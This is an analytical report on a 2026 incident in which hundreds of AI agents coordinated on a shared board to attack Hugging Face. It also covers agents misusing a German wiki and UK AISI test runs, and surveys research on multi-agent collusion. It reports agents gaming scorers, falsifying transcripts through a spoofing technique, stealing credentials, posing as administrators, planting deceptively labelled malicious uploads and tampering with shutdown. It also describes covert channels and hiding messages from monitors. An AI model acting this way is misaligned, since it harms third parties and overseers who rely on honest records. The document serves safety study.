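Hugging Face suffered less damage than this degree of access might suggest. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the customer content accessed consisted of five datasets, whose names suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a similar test.

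Hugging Face's engineers recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to extracts skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak at 7,677 on 11 July, the day METR found the most messages. These figures are independent evidence of the attack's timing and size. But Hugging Face described its attacker as one autonomous agent driven by several OpenAI models, and the evidence that hundreds of agents were cooperating comes from OpenAI's data.

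### How the agents organised themselves

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent found the board and saw that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent began dividing the work among other agents and became the board's main coordinator.

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. These made up nearly 20% of all assignments on the board at first, and averaged about 10% over the coordinator's active periods. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. But it never controlled the whole group, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

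The agents also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One team had put an easier version of a target program into shared storage, where only the owner was allowed to write. The file disappeared and the owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It checked how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

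These rules did not always work well. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

Two agents seem to have invented mailboxes independently. By the evening of 9 July, the list of messages was inconveniently long, and one agent created a folder for replies addressed to it, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same problem, created its own folder and told others how to use it. Other agents copied this idea, and one of them eventually received 124 entries. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so it is less surprising that two of them had the same idea than it would be if they were two people. Their similarity may also explain why they often understood messages that seemed to contain too little information.

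On 13 July, an agent mixed up two names and posted a message under the wrong one, which triggered an action nobody wanted. Agents responded by signing messages cryptographically, so that readers could check whether the same agent had written them. At least 19 agents published keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and also began signing messages.

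### Experiments that could end an agent's run

Each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not watch the scorer. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board afterwards. The program could help only the other agents, and a malfunction might spoil the result of the agent that left it. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. The first successful reports showed only that something had read the flag. The coordinator then appointed agents to recruit more volunteers. On 11 July, one volunteer, with help from several other agents, obtained the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

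The agent that had suggested the idea deleted its own program minutes before submitting because it had decided the risk to its score was too high.

In other experiments, agents deliberately disabled their own target programs to see whether an easier version would load instead. If this failed, they could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail the task. One agent agreed to take part and then asked for a delay. Another agent pressured it, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise. METR did not establish whether it went through with the experiment.

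Volunteering may have been less altruistic than it looks, although some agents called it altruism. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and several volunteers thought they were poisoned. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These volunteers probably had more to lose than they thought, since a poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

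Trying to falsify transcripts was also risky, and several agents seem to have crashed their own runs in early attempts. By 13 July, at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those METR examined, contained false records of what an agent had done or seen. All the cases METR noticed were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents wrote much more about deceiving the scorer than about deceiving people, but they did give harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they uploaded to Hugging Face.

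The two main reports are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found false output in transcripts that OpenAI supplied as the record of the runs.

### Why the agents joined

METR used AI agents to analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

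| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

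About 60 of the 100 were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. The difference matters because a stolen solution helps only agents with that task, while a way to fool the scorer could help every agent on the board. But the motives overlap, since an agent might want records of other runs for either purpose. METR also did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

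Only 21 agents cited helping others, which suggests that most joined because they expected something useful for their own tasks. But elsewhere on the board, agents often shared discoveries that did not clearly benefit them. METR found very few explicit trades and did not notice agents leaving the common work to others to focus on their own tasks. One researcher's remark about the agents' training in collaboration suggests that some may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

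Transcripts that METR examined show that many agents knew the attack was outside their intended scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This evidence counts against Fortune's earlier report in July (2026) that the models may not have considered their actions cheating.

One agent did refuse. It inferred that another agent was behind a suspicious Hugging Face account and reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that this was malicious activity it should avoid. A few others limited what they did. One found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. A fellow agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security),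 and the first agent complied.

No agent is known to have told a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered it. Some decided reporting was not their task, or saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Others treated the board as the proper authority and reported problems there.

### What the agents got wrong

The attack gave the agents very little they could use. Their coordinator assigned agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets, but they found none. METR could not determine whether the agents ever had a good reason to expect one.

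The plan to replace target programs also failed. Agents built easier versions of many targets and got some into Artifactory's storage, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran one. METR thinks the plan may have had no chance of working, because the tests might never have loaded programs from that location.

Agents spent days studying why their sandboxes sometimes reset. They first blamed a lack of memory, but then others reported resets without any memory problem. One agent predicted the next reset from very little evidence, and it did not happen when predicted. Another persuaded several agents to rush their experiments before a wave of resets that never came. Then one agent tried to cause a reset and vanished, and the rest warned one another not to repeat the test.

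The agents also got in one another's way. Some set off false alarms while testing their reporting programs and had to apologise. One found that somebody had overwritten its files despite its request to leave them alone, and wrote that whoever did it must be reckless or malicious. Another complained that many agents were ignoring a hold that it was still respecting.

By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to cheat the scorer they imagined or to remove old evidence from their transcripts. It is unclear what they would have achieved with more time, since the leading agents stopped suddenly. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

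### How reliable is the evidence?

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the independent investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 80 transcripts, later about 285, and an analysis by OpenAI suggested that these covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their collection, so they had probably seen nearly all the participants. They didn't learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some records.

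Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were studying. One described a deceptive upload to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no case of its analysis agents lying, but could not rule it out. So the counts of participants and messages are more reliable than the classifications of motives.

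The original records may not be intact either. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control of the servers that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, but could not check because it did not have the transcripts from that day.

OpenAI also chose the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and commented on the report's emphasis and tone. The investigators accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they noted in the report anything important to their conclusions that OpenAI removed. They also acknowledge that, in some decisions about wording and redactions, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

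These terms are a reason for caution, but METR published so much damaging detail that the terms probably did not make the agents look better than they were. They did more to limit which questions the investigators could answer. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

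## Does it happen elsewhere, and can a group do more than its members?

Agents have coordinated without permission in at least two other settings. From May 2026, OpenAI's agents used public websites to pass one another answers to a test. In July, agents running mostly on an Anthropic model left instructions for one another during tests by a UK government body. The behaviour has thus occurred on more than one server and with more than one company's models. Nobody knows how common it is, and researchers have only partly measured how much more a group of agents can do when they communicate than when they work apart.

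### The German wiki

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit, had received only about 20 edits in the decade before AI agents turned it into a message board, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Four researchers (Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen) reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history and published a report on 4 September through a group called the Nightingale Collective. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

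Press accounts of the scale differ. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names the agents chose for themselves. One agent may have used several names, so the number of agents is unknown.

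The agents were doing web research in timed rounds. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* reports that they had much less time to find an answer after the first round, and that some received questions other agents had already answered. The agents used the wiki to tell one another which questions might come next, so an agent that read the right page could skip the research.

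This violated OpenAI's instructions, which allowed the agents to read websites but explicitly prohibited them from posting or changing anything (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*). The first notes on OpenAI's internal package server were a milder case, because those agents had a login that let them write files.

The wiki's agents also persisted when people got in their way. Some posed as one of the site's administrators. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page, and new posts appeared faster than the administrator could remove old ones. The deletions did not stop the group, but Nolan reports that the activity ended abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down.

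The evidence for this episode is limited to the posts, whereas METR could read the July agents' reasoning. The posts show that agents shared answers, but not how many agents used them or how much their scores improved. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called the episode a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that description. The episode matters here mainly because the agents coordinated in violation of an explicit rule, which they could do without hacking anything.

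### More websites, but perhaps not more cases

Within days, other people had found similar messages elsewhere. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* draws on six sets of investigators, who all put the number of additional sites at more than ten. One counted 18, and Von Arx's group found credible evidence on 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up for a high-school class in 2008. Reuters could not verify every claim, and it described the behaviour as closer in some ways to spam than to hacking.

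Many of the investigators searched for text, usernames or obscure questions that also appeared on the German wiki. This is a sensible way to find more traces of the same agents, but it would probably miss agents from another company, or OpenAI agents with a different task. Twenty sites found this way are better evidence of one persistent group than of twenty separate ones. Volunteers have since found more candidates, but most are just a handful of posts that nobody has traced to a company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

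The wiki's agents seem to have been a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think so because the wiki's agents had permission to use the web, while the others had to break out of a sandbox. The two cases may still share a cause. OpenAI's own review found that training had reinforced some of its models' use of improvised channels, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the wiki's agents had the same training.

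The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for the same behaviour on its own sites and did not find it. *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (5 October 2026) describes unauthorised edits, unsuccessful attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests, all of which the foundation attributes to OpenAI's agents. Some agents wrote notes about their tasks in the same tool, but this did not appear to lead to coordination. A shared place to write is evidently not enough for agents to coordinate. They may also need to find one another's notes and have some use for them, as the wiki's agents did because their questions overlapped.

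### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides the best evidence from outside OpenAI. Its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. They gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. On 28 July 2026 they noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and stopped all the runs within an hour.

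AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the tests, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Most of this was not coordination. In the most serious case, a single agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it. To an outsider, this might have looked like the work of a group. The volunteer refused the code.

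Only one of the four behaviours that AISI highlights involved cooperation between agents. An agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files, with instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and used. AISI does not say how many of the 19 actions were part of this exchange. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the institute calls the GitHub repository a shared "message board" and that most of the runs involved used Mythos 5.

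AISI had not told its agents to stay off GitHub or to leave other people alone. It had previously thought such instructions unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake is only part of the explanation. These runs are weaker evidence than the wiki that agents will coordinate against an order, but better evidence that the tendency extends beyond OpenAI's models.

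If later agents picked up what an earlier one had left, the ten runs were not independent, so "10 out of 122" is not a reliable estimate of how often an agent would misbehave on its own.

### How common is it?

Other reports of misbehaving agents are mostly not about coordination. In May 2026, METR published a survey of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* does not break down the 44 by whether agents worked together. METR has since proposed that investigators of serious incidents establish whether instances of a model colluded.

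*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes a possible example from another company, in which a group of Google DeepMind agents began "cheating and counter-cheating" while solving mathematics problems. DeepMind had put the agents together on purpose, so only the cheating could have been unsanctioned.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, was much larger but is poor evidence of unsanctioned coordination. It claimed 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind them, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Even the genuine conversations between agents were authorised, since the site exists for that purpose.

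Companies also decide most of what the public hears. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode until journalists had reported it, and no US law required the company to do so. The known cases therefore show that unsanctioned coordination recurs, but they are not enough to estimate how often it happens.

### More agents, or agents that talk?

According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Politico that his biggest worry about the Hugging Face attack was that a thousand communicating agents had produced behaviour no single agent could have. METR reached a similar but more cautious judgement. Neither had a comparison group, and a thousand agents can do things that one usually can't, even without communicating.

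Suppose that an agent has a probability $p$ of getting past a barrier. If $N$ isolated agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If 1,000 agents each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. An observer who saw only the success might credit teamwork when it came from the large number of attempts.

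Communication makes a bigger difference when a task needs several discoveries. Suppose an attack needs three, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An isolated agent has to make all three itself, which has a probability of one in a million. Among 1,000 isolated agents, the chance that any of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01^3)^{1000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

If the agents share everything they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery:

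$$\left[1-(1-0.01)^{1000}\right]^3 > 99.9\%.$$

These figures are invented, but the attack on Hugging Face partly fit this pattern, since hundreds of agents relied on what a few had found.

The calculation overstates what the group can do in two ways. It assumes that agents make discoveries independently, but copies of one model may all miss the same step, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes. It also assumes that agents communicate without effort or error, which the July agents did not.

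### What teams do on a fixed budget

Experiments on authorised teamwork show the net effect of these gains and losses. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 that divided a research question among helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test, the team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone.

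But the team also did far more computing. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and its teams used about 15 times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem.

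In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues held the token budget constant while testing 180 combinations of tasks, ways of organising the agents, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared single agents, groups of isolated agents whose answers were simply combined, and teams whose agents communicated through a coordinator, directly with one another, or both.

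The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of a question, teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. In web browsing, agents that talked directly to one another did about 9% better, while a coordinator made almost no difference. In a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The researchers also estimated that isolated agents amplified errors about 17-fold, while teams with a coordinator that could catch mistakes amplified them about fourfold.

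This is good evidence that communication can help even without extra computing, but it doesn't help everywhere. Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela (2026) gave teams and single agents equal numbers of reasoning tokens for questions that require linking several facts. The single agents consistently matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela argue that information gets lost when one agent summarises its work for another.

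Searching for a way past a barrier is probably more like the financial task than the planning one, because many agents can try different routes at once. This is an inference, since none of these experiments included a barrier.

Teams also fail for reasons that better models may not remove. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in records from seven popular systems. Agents withheld information that others needed, ignored what they were told, repeated finished steps and stopped too early. Most of the models are now well out of date, but in February 2026 Anthropic reported a similar problem with a newer one, Claude Opus 4.6. Sixteen agents were writing a compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run). When they tried to compile the Linux operating system with it, they all got stuck on the same bug and overwrote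 one another's fixes. The researcher in charge, Nicholas Carlini, had to change the setup so that they worked on different bugs.

The July agents had no Carlini, only rules of their own making.

### Will models cooperate without being told to?

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University looked for coordination among agents that could not communicate. Each agent in a group chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjust in the same way, they are likely to overshoot, so it helps if they settle into different roles.

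Riedl used information theory to test whether the agents' choices together predicted the group's next move better than the choices taken separately. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents with no special instructions affected one another over time but showed little alignment towards the goal. When he gave each agent a personality, the agents developed stable differences. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their choices began to complement one another. The goal was authorised, and much of the change came from a sentence in the prompt. The study shows that agents can coordinate with very little information, but not that they tend to do so against their instructions.

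Potter, Crispino and colleagues come closer to that in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They gave seven models office-style tasks in which doing the work properly would cause another model to be shut down. Nobody asked the seven to protect the other model, and they learned only that they had dealt with it before. Some still changed settings to prevent the shutdown or deliberately introduced errors into their work. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown mechanism about 15% of the time when the other model had been uncooperative, and nearly always when that model had been cooperative.

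These are high rates, and the behaviour clearly went against what the operators wanted. But only one agent was real, and it acted on behalf of a model that existed only as a description, so the experiments didn't test whether two real agents would have agreed on a plan. The researchers also designed the scenarios to produce this behaviour, so the percentages don't indicate how often it would occur in ordinary work.

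Nakamura and colleagues did test interacting agents with *Colosseum*. When the researchers gave some of the agents a private channel, most of the models tended to collude. But agents often planned in their messages to collude, then made choices that did little or no harm to the shared task. Counting only suspicious messages would therefore have overestimated the damage. Outsiders have only messages from the wiki, so they could make the same mistake there.

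Earlier researchers worried mainly about secret codes. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues tested whether models could hide messages inside innocent-looking text. Models at the time had limited ability to do this, although GPT-4 was noticeably better than its predecessors. A year later, Zolkowski and colleagues found that leading models still could not get short hidden messages past a monitor under normal conditions, but sometimes could when given private space to work and allowed to agree on a code. The agents of 2026 mostly wrote to one another in ordinary language, on servers and websites that nobody was watching closely enough.

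### The missing comparison

The table sets out how each piece of evidence bears on unsanctioned coordination.

| Evidence | Did anyone tell the agents to cooperate? | Was the comparison one agent with the same total budget? | Did the aim go against instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | No | No comparison | Yes |
| AISI's runs | No | No comparison | Outside the test's scope, but not specifically forbidden |
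| Anthropic's research system | Yes | No, the team used more | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, except the isolated agents | Yes | No |
| Tran and Kiela | Yes | Yes, in reasoning tokens | No |
| Cemri and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Riedl | They had a shared goal, and some had a prompt to consider the others | No | No |
| Potter and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Nakamura and colleagues | They had a shared task, and some had a private channel | No | Yes, against the shared task |

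The studies with a matched budget all concern authorised work, so none of them covers agents going against instructions. An experiment could fill this gap by giving the same model the same difficult tasks in a sealed copy of a real network, with the same safeguards and the same total number of tokens. It would compare groups of isolated agents, groups whose agents could exchange messages, and a single agent with the entire budget. Researchers would measure how often each condition got past a safeguard, rather than how many tasks it solved.

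A fourth condition could let agents share findings but not make requests. This would help distinguish the effect of information from the effect of recruitment, which need different safeguards. An operator might limit the effect of information by keeping credentials and test answers out of reach, but would have to address recruitment by stopping agents from contacting one another or by training them to refuse each other's requests.

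The July records can't substitute for such an experiment. Agents with more time were more likely to join the attack, so those that joined already differed from those that didn't. AISI's runs have a similar problem, since later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind.

It is also unknown how often an agent that finds a message board ignores it. The wiki's edit history doesn't record these cases, because an agent that read a page and went back to its own work left no edit.

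## What is the case that cooperating AI systems differ in kind?

The recorded incidents show that agents can cooperate without permission. This is a new kind of problem only if engineers could close every opening the agents used in those incidents and still be unable to treat agents like pumps and relays. There are five arguments for thinking so. Two of them, about searching for gaps and tampering with evidence, apply even to an agent working alone, though cooperation makes both worse. The other three apply only to groups.

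### Who makes the case, and how far they go

Few people defend all five arguments, and the best-known proponents make narrower claims. Hammond and colleagues made the broadest of these in 2025, before there had been a large incident. They objected that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and they asked for new tests of how models cooperate and how groups of them fail. One risk factor they list is emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that a group has but its members lack. But they were setting a research agenda, and they wrote only that existing work would not necessarily cover such risks.

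Bariach and Law's point about "unruly swarms" is that aligned agents need not form an aligned collective, so we can't infer that the whole is safe because its parts are. Leveson had already said the same of ordinary machinery, so this point alone doesn't show that AI agents differ in kind from aircraft.

Stuart Russell's remark about a thousand communicating agents concerns what the group managed to do. According to Antena 3, which reports in Romanian what he told Politico, he also thought this showed that the incident was far more serious than OpenAI first admitted. The experts Politico consulted wanted developers to test agents in large numbers instead of one at a time. They also wanted controls as rigorous as the nuclear industry's, which suggests they thought that industry's approach still had some use.

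Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, makes the strongest claims about severity. Writing in a personal capacity, she said the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company. Someone could accept these judgements about where the behaviour is heading and still think the right response is to apply familiar safety methods much more strictly.

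### Agents search for gaps

An agent that meets an obstacle tries something else, and once it finds an opening, it can use it again. By contrast, a relay that sticks once in 10,000 operations does not learn to stick more often. Suppose a barrier has 1,000 possible routes through it, and only one works. A device that picks a route at random each time will get through about once in 1,000 attempts, however long it runs. An agent that rules out each route that fails will get through by the thousandth attempt, and can then get through every time.

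As with the burglar and the lock, engineers then need to know the best attack the agents can find, not an average failure rate. On this argument, fault trees wrongly assume that components do not look for gaps and that their failures have stable rates.

The July agents kept searching after they had what they needed. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it. She calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle," a view that still allows for better sandboxes as one measure among several.

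A good reply to this argument is that an AI developer, unlike a bank guarding against burglars, can test its defences against the actual attacker. It can run the same model against the same barrier thousands of times and count the escapes to get a real failure rate. It can also change the model or its instructions and software, which made a large difference in OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident.

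The rate at which agents get past a barrier in repeated trials holds only for the model, the barrier and the information available during those trials. When one agent posted instructions for extracting data from a Hugging Face server, the odds of extracting it changed for hundreds of others, although nobody had altered the model or the server. Repeated trials are good at exposing a weak barrier, but they give much less assurance that a barrier will hold next month, when an agent may find a password left online.

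### Agents can link themselves together

In the common-cause formula, the shared fraction $\beta$ is a property of the design, and engineers expect it to stay constant until someone modifies the plant.

Agents can increase their ability to coordinate after launch. Before the July agents had exchanged any messages, they could see traces of one another's package downloads. In METR's paraphrase, one agent reasoned that other users' paths were visible in the package store's cache (its record of recent requests) and that this was important. The traces were harmless until an agent found a use for them. Within days, hundreds of agents were using the same stolen access in the same attack.

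A sense of collective identity may spread among agents as well as information. The forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that reading the board led agents to identify more strongly as members of a collective. It draws on work by Douglas and colleagues, who found that a model's account of what it is (one running copy, say, or a whole family of models) shifts easily with context and affects how it behaves. If agents' identities shifted this way in July, those that were willing to stay within their instructions at launch might have become less willing afterward, though this is still a hypothesis about the incident.

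Copies of one model share every flaw, but they don't share everything they learn. Because of the shared flaws, one could object that the copies were never independent, so a careful analyst would have set $\beta$ close to one at the start, and the agents could hardly have raised it. But identical agents with different tasks encounter different information, and only one of them may happen to find a working password. Without a link between the agents, only that agent can use it.

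The objection suggests a sensible way to apply the old methods. Under the FAA's rule, a set of failures counts as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. An operator could likewise treat any number of agents as a single component that might fail all at once. The calculations would still work, but extra agents would add no protection. An agent set to watch other agents wouldn't count as a safeguard unless the operator could show that they had no way to influence it. The main protection would have to come from equipment that isn't an agent.

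Another reply is that OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, called this behaviour very difficult to train. On this view, unwanted coordination is a side effect of a deliberate training choice, which developers could change.

The origin of a cooperative habit affects whether anyone can restore the independence assumption, though not whether it has already failed. Commercial incentives work against restoring it. Understanding AI describes groups of agents as a possible new way to improve performance, since they turn extra computing power into results much as longer reasoning did. Developers would therefore need models that cooperate readily when told to and refuse otherwise, which is harder than removing the habit altogether.

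### Almost any shared resource can carry messages

Two agents can communicate if one can change something the other can observe, such as a file's name, whether the file exists, or how long a shared server takes to respond. Even a slow channel can be useful. A 40-character password drawn from 64 possible symbols contains 240 bits, so an agent sending one bit per second could transmit it in four minutes.

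This is a problem for any method that begins with a list of the paths between components, as fault trees and Leveson's control diagrams both do. Agents' permissions turned out to be a poor guide to those paths, although checking them is the obvious way to compile the list. METR explains that agents could post on the main July board with the minimal permissions for installing packages. OpenAI therefore could not have withdrawn those permissions without also preventing the agents from installing anything. The researchers who uncovered the German wiki activity, quoted by Clark, describe agents that found a way to write to the site using their read access. An analyst working from a list of permissions would probably have marked both paths as one-way.

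The agents also had spare channels. Besides the main board and its predecessor, Cotra mentions two more on the same package server and at least two places on the open internet, including datasets on Hugging Face.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) raises a related worry that interactions among agents connected to digital services and physical systems would create dependencies that are hard to understand. These dependencies would make it harder to predict how a cyber-incident might spread.

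The most direct answer is to have the agents share nothing. If each agent has its own machine, its own copy of every package and no network connection, analysts have almost no paths between agents to list. A test like ExploitGym could probably run this way, with some added expense and inconvenience, so the argument is weak for sealed tests.

The case is much stronger for agents at work. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes personal agents that read their owners' email and financial records and contact companies on their behalf. One asked an airline to extend a credit that was about to expire. The newsletter predicts that agents like these will overwhelm companies' customer-service agents with negotiations. Their job requires them to communicate with strangers' agents, and no operator controls both ends of the channel.

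Perrow had already concluded that nobody could list every interaction in a complex plant. But the interactions he described were accidental, and an engineer who found one could remove it. An AI agent that loses a useful channel for coordinating with other agents may look for a replacement, so closing a listed channel can lead to a new one that isn't on the list.

### Agents can affect the evidence about themselves

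Safety cases rest on test results and records, and engineers assume that the equipment affects these only through its ordinary performance. If agents can recognise a test or alter a log, good results are weaker evidence than they look.

Some invented figures show how much weaker. Suppose reviewers are 90% confident that a model is safe. A safe model produces a clean record 95% of the time, and an unsafe one does so 5% of the time. After seeing a clean record, the reviewers should be more confident:

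$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05} \approx 99.4\%.$$

Now suppose the unsafe model can fake a clean record 95% of the time. Both kinds of model then produce clean records equally often, so the reviewers' confidence should stay at 90%, however many records of this kind they collect.

The July agents were still some way from being able to do this, but they were working on it. Of the agents whose transcripts METR examined, at least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts by a strict count, and about half did by looser criteria. Their best technique involved breaking out of the container (the closed compartment where an agent's commands ran) and replacing part of the software that carried out commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL",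 followed by the output "SPOOFTEST", which came from a hidden command.

Cooperation helped this technique spread. The agents that developed it packaged it for others and posted it, and another agent soon asked whether the technique could fake capturing a flag. The original agents replied that it could, but at first advised against trying.

Operators can address much of this by keeping records where agents cannot reach them. Even the best technique left visible traces, because the transcript recorded the commands an agent used to set it up. The agents also made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which appears in the same transcripts. METR suggests that they may have learned to disregard it because OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning. This helped investigators greatly, but it results from how one company trained its models, and a different training method could change it.

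Secure records also leave the other half of the problem unsolved. They show accurately what an agent did in a test, but the agent may have done it because it was a test. OpenAI calls reasoning about the evaluation "metagaming", according to War on the Rocks, and Cotra told Axios that even she was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer. Before engineers could again assume that tests predict how agents behave in use, they would need tests that agents cannot tell apart from real work. Such tests are harder to build when agents share what they notice, since only one agent has to spot the difference and tell the others. The agents on the German wiki were already warning one another which questions were coming.

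Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to meeting both parts of the test for a new kind of problem. Unlike the argument about channels, it applies even to agents that are completely isolated. But the evidence for it is limited, given its importance. The agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and METR found no sign in their written reasoning that they altered transcripts to mislead people.

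### Groups divide the work

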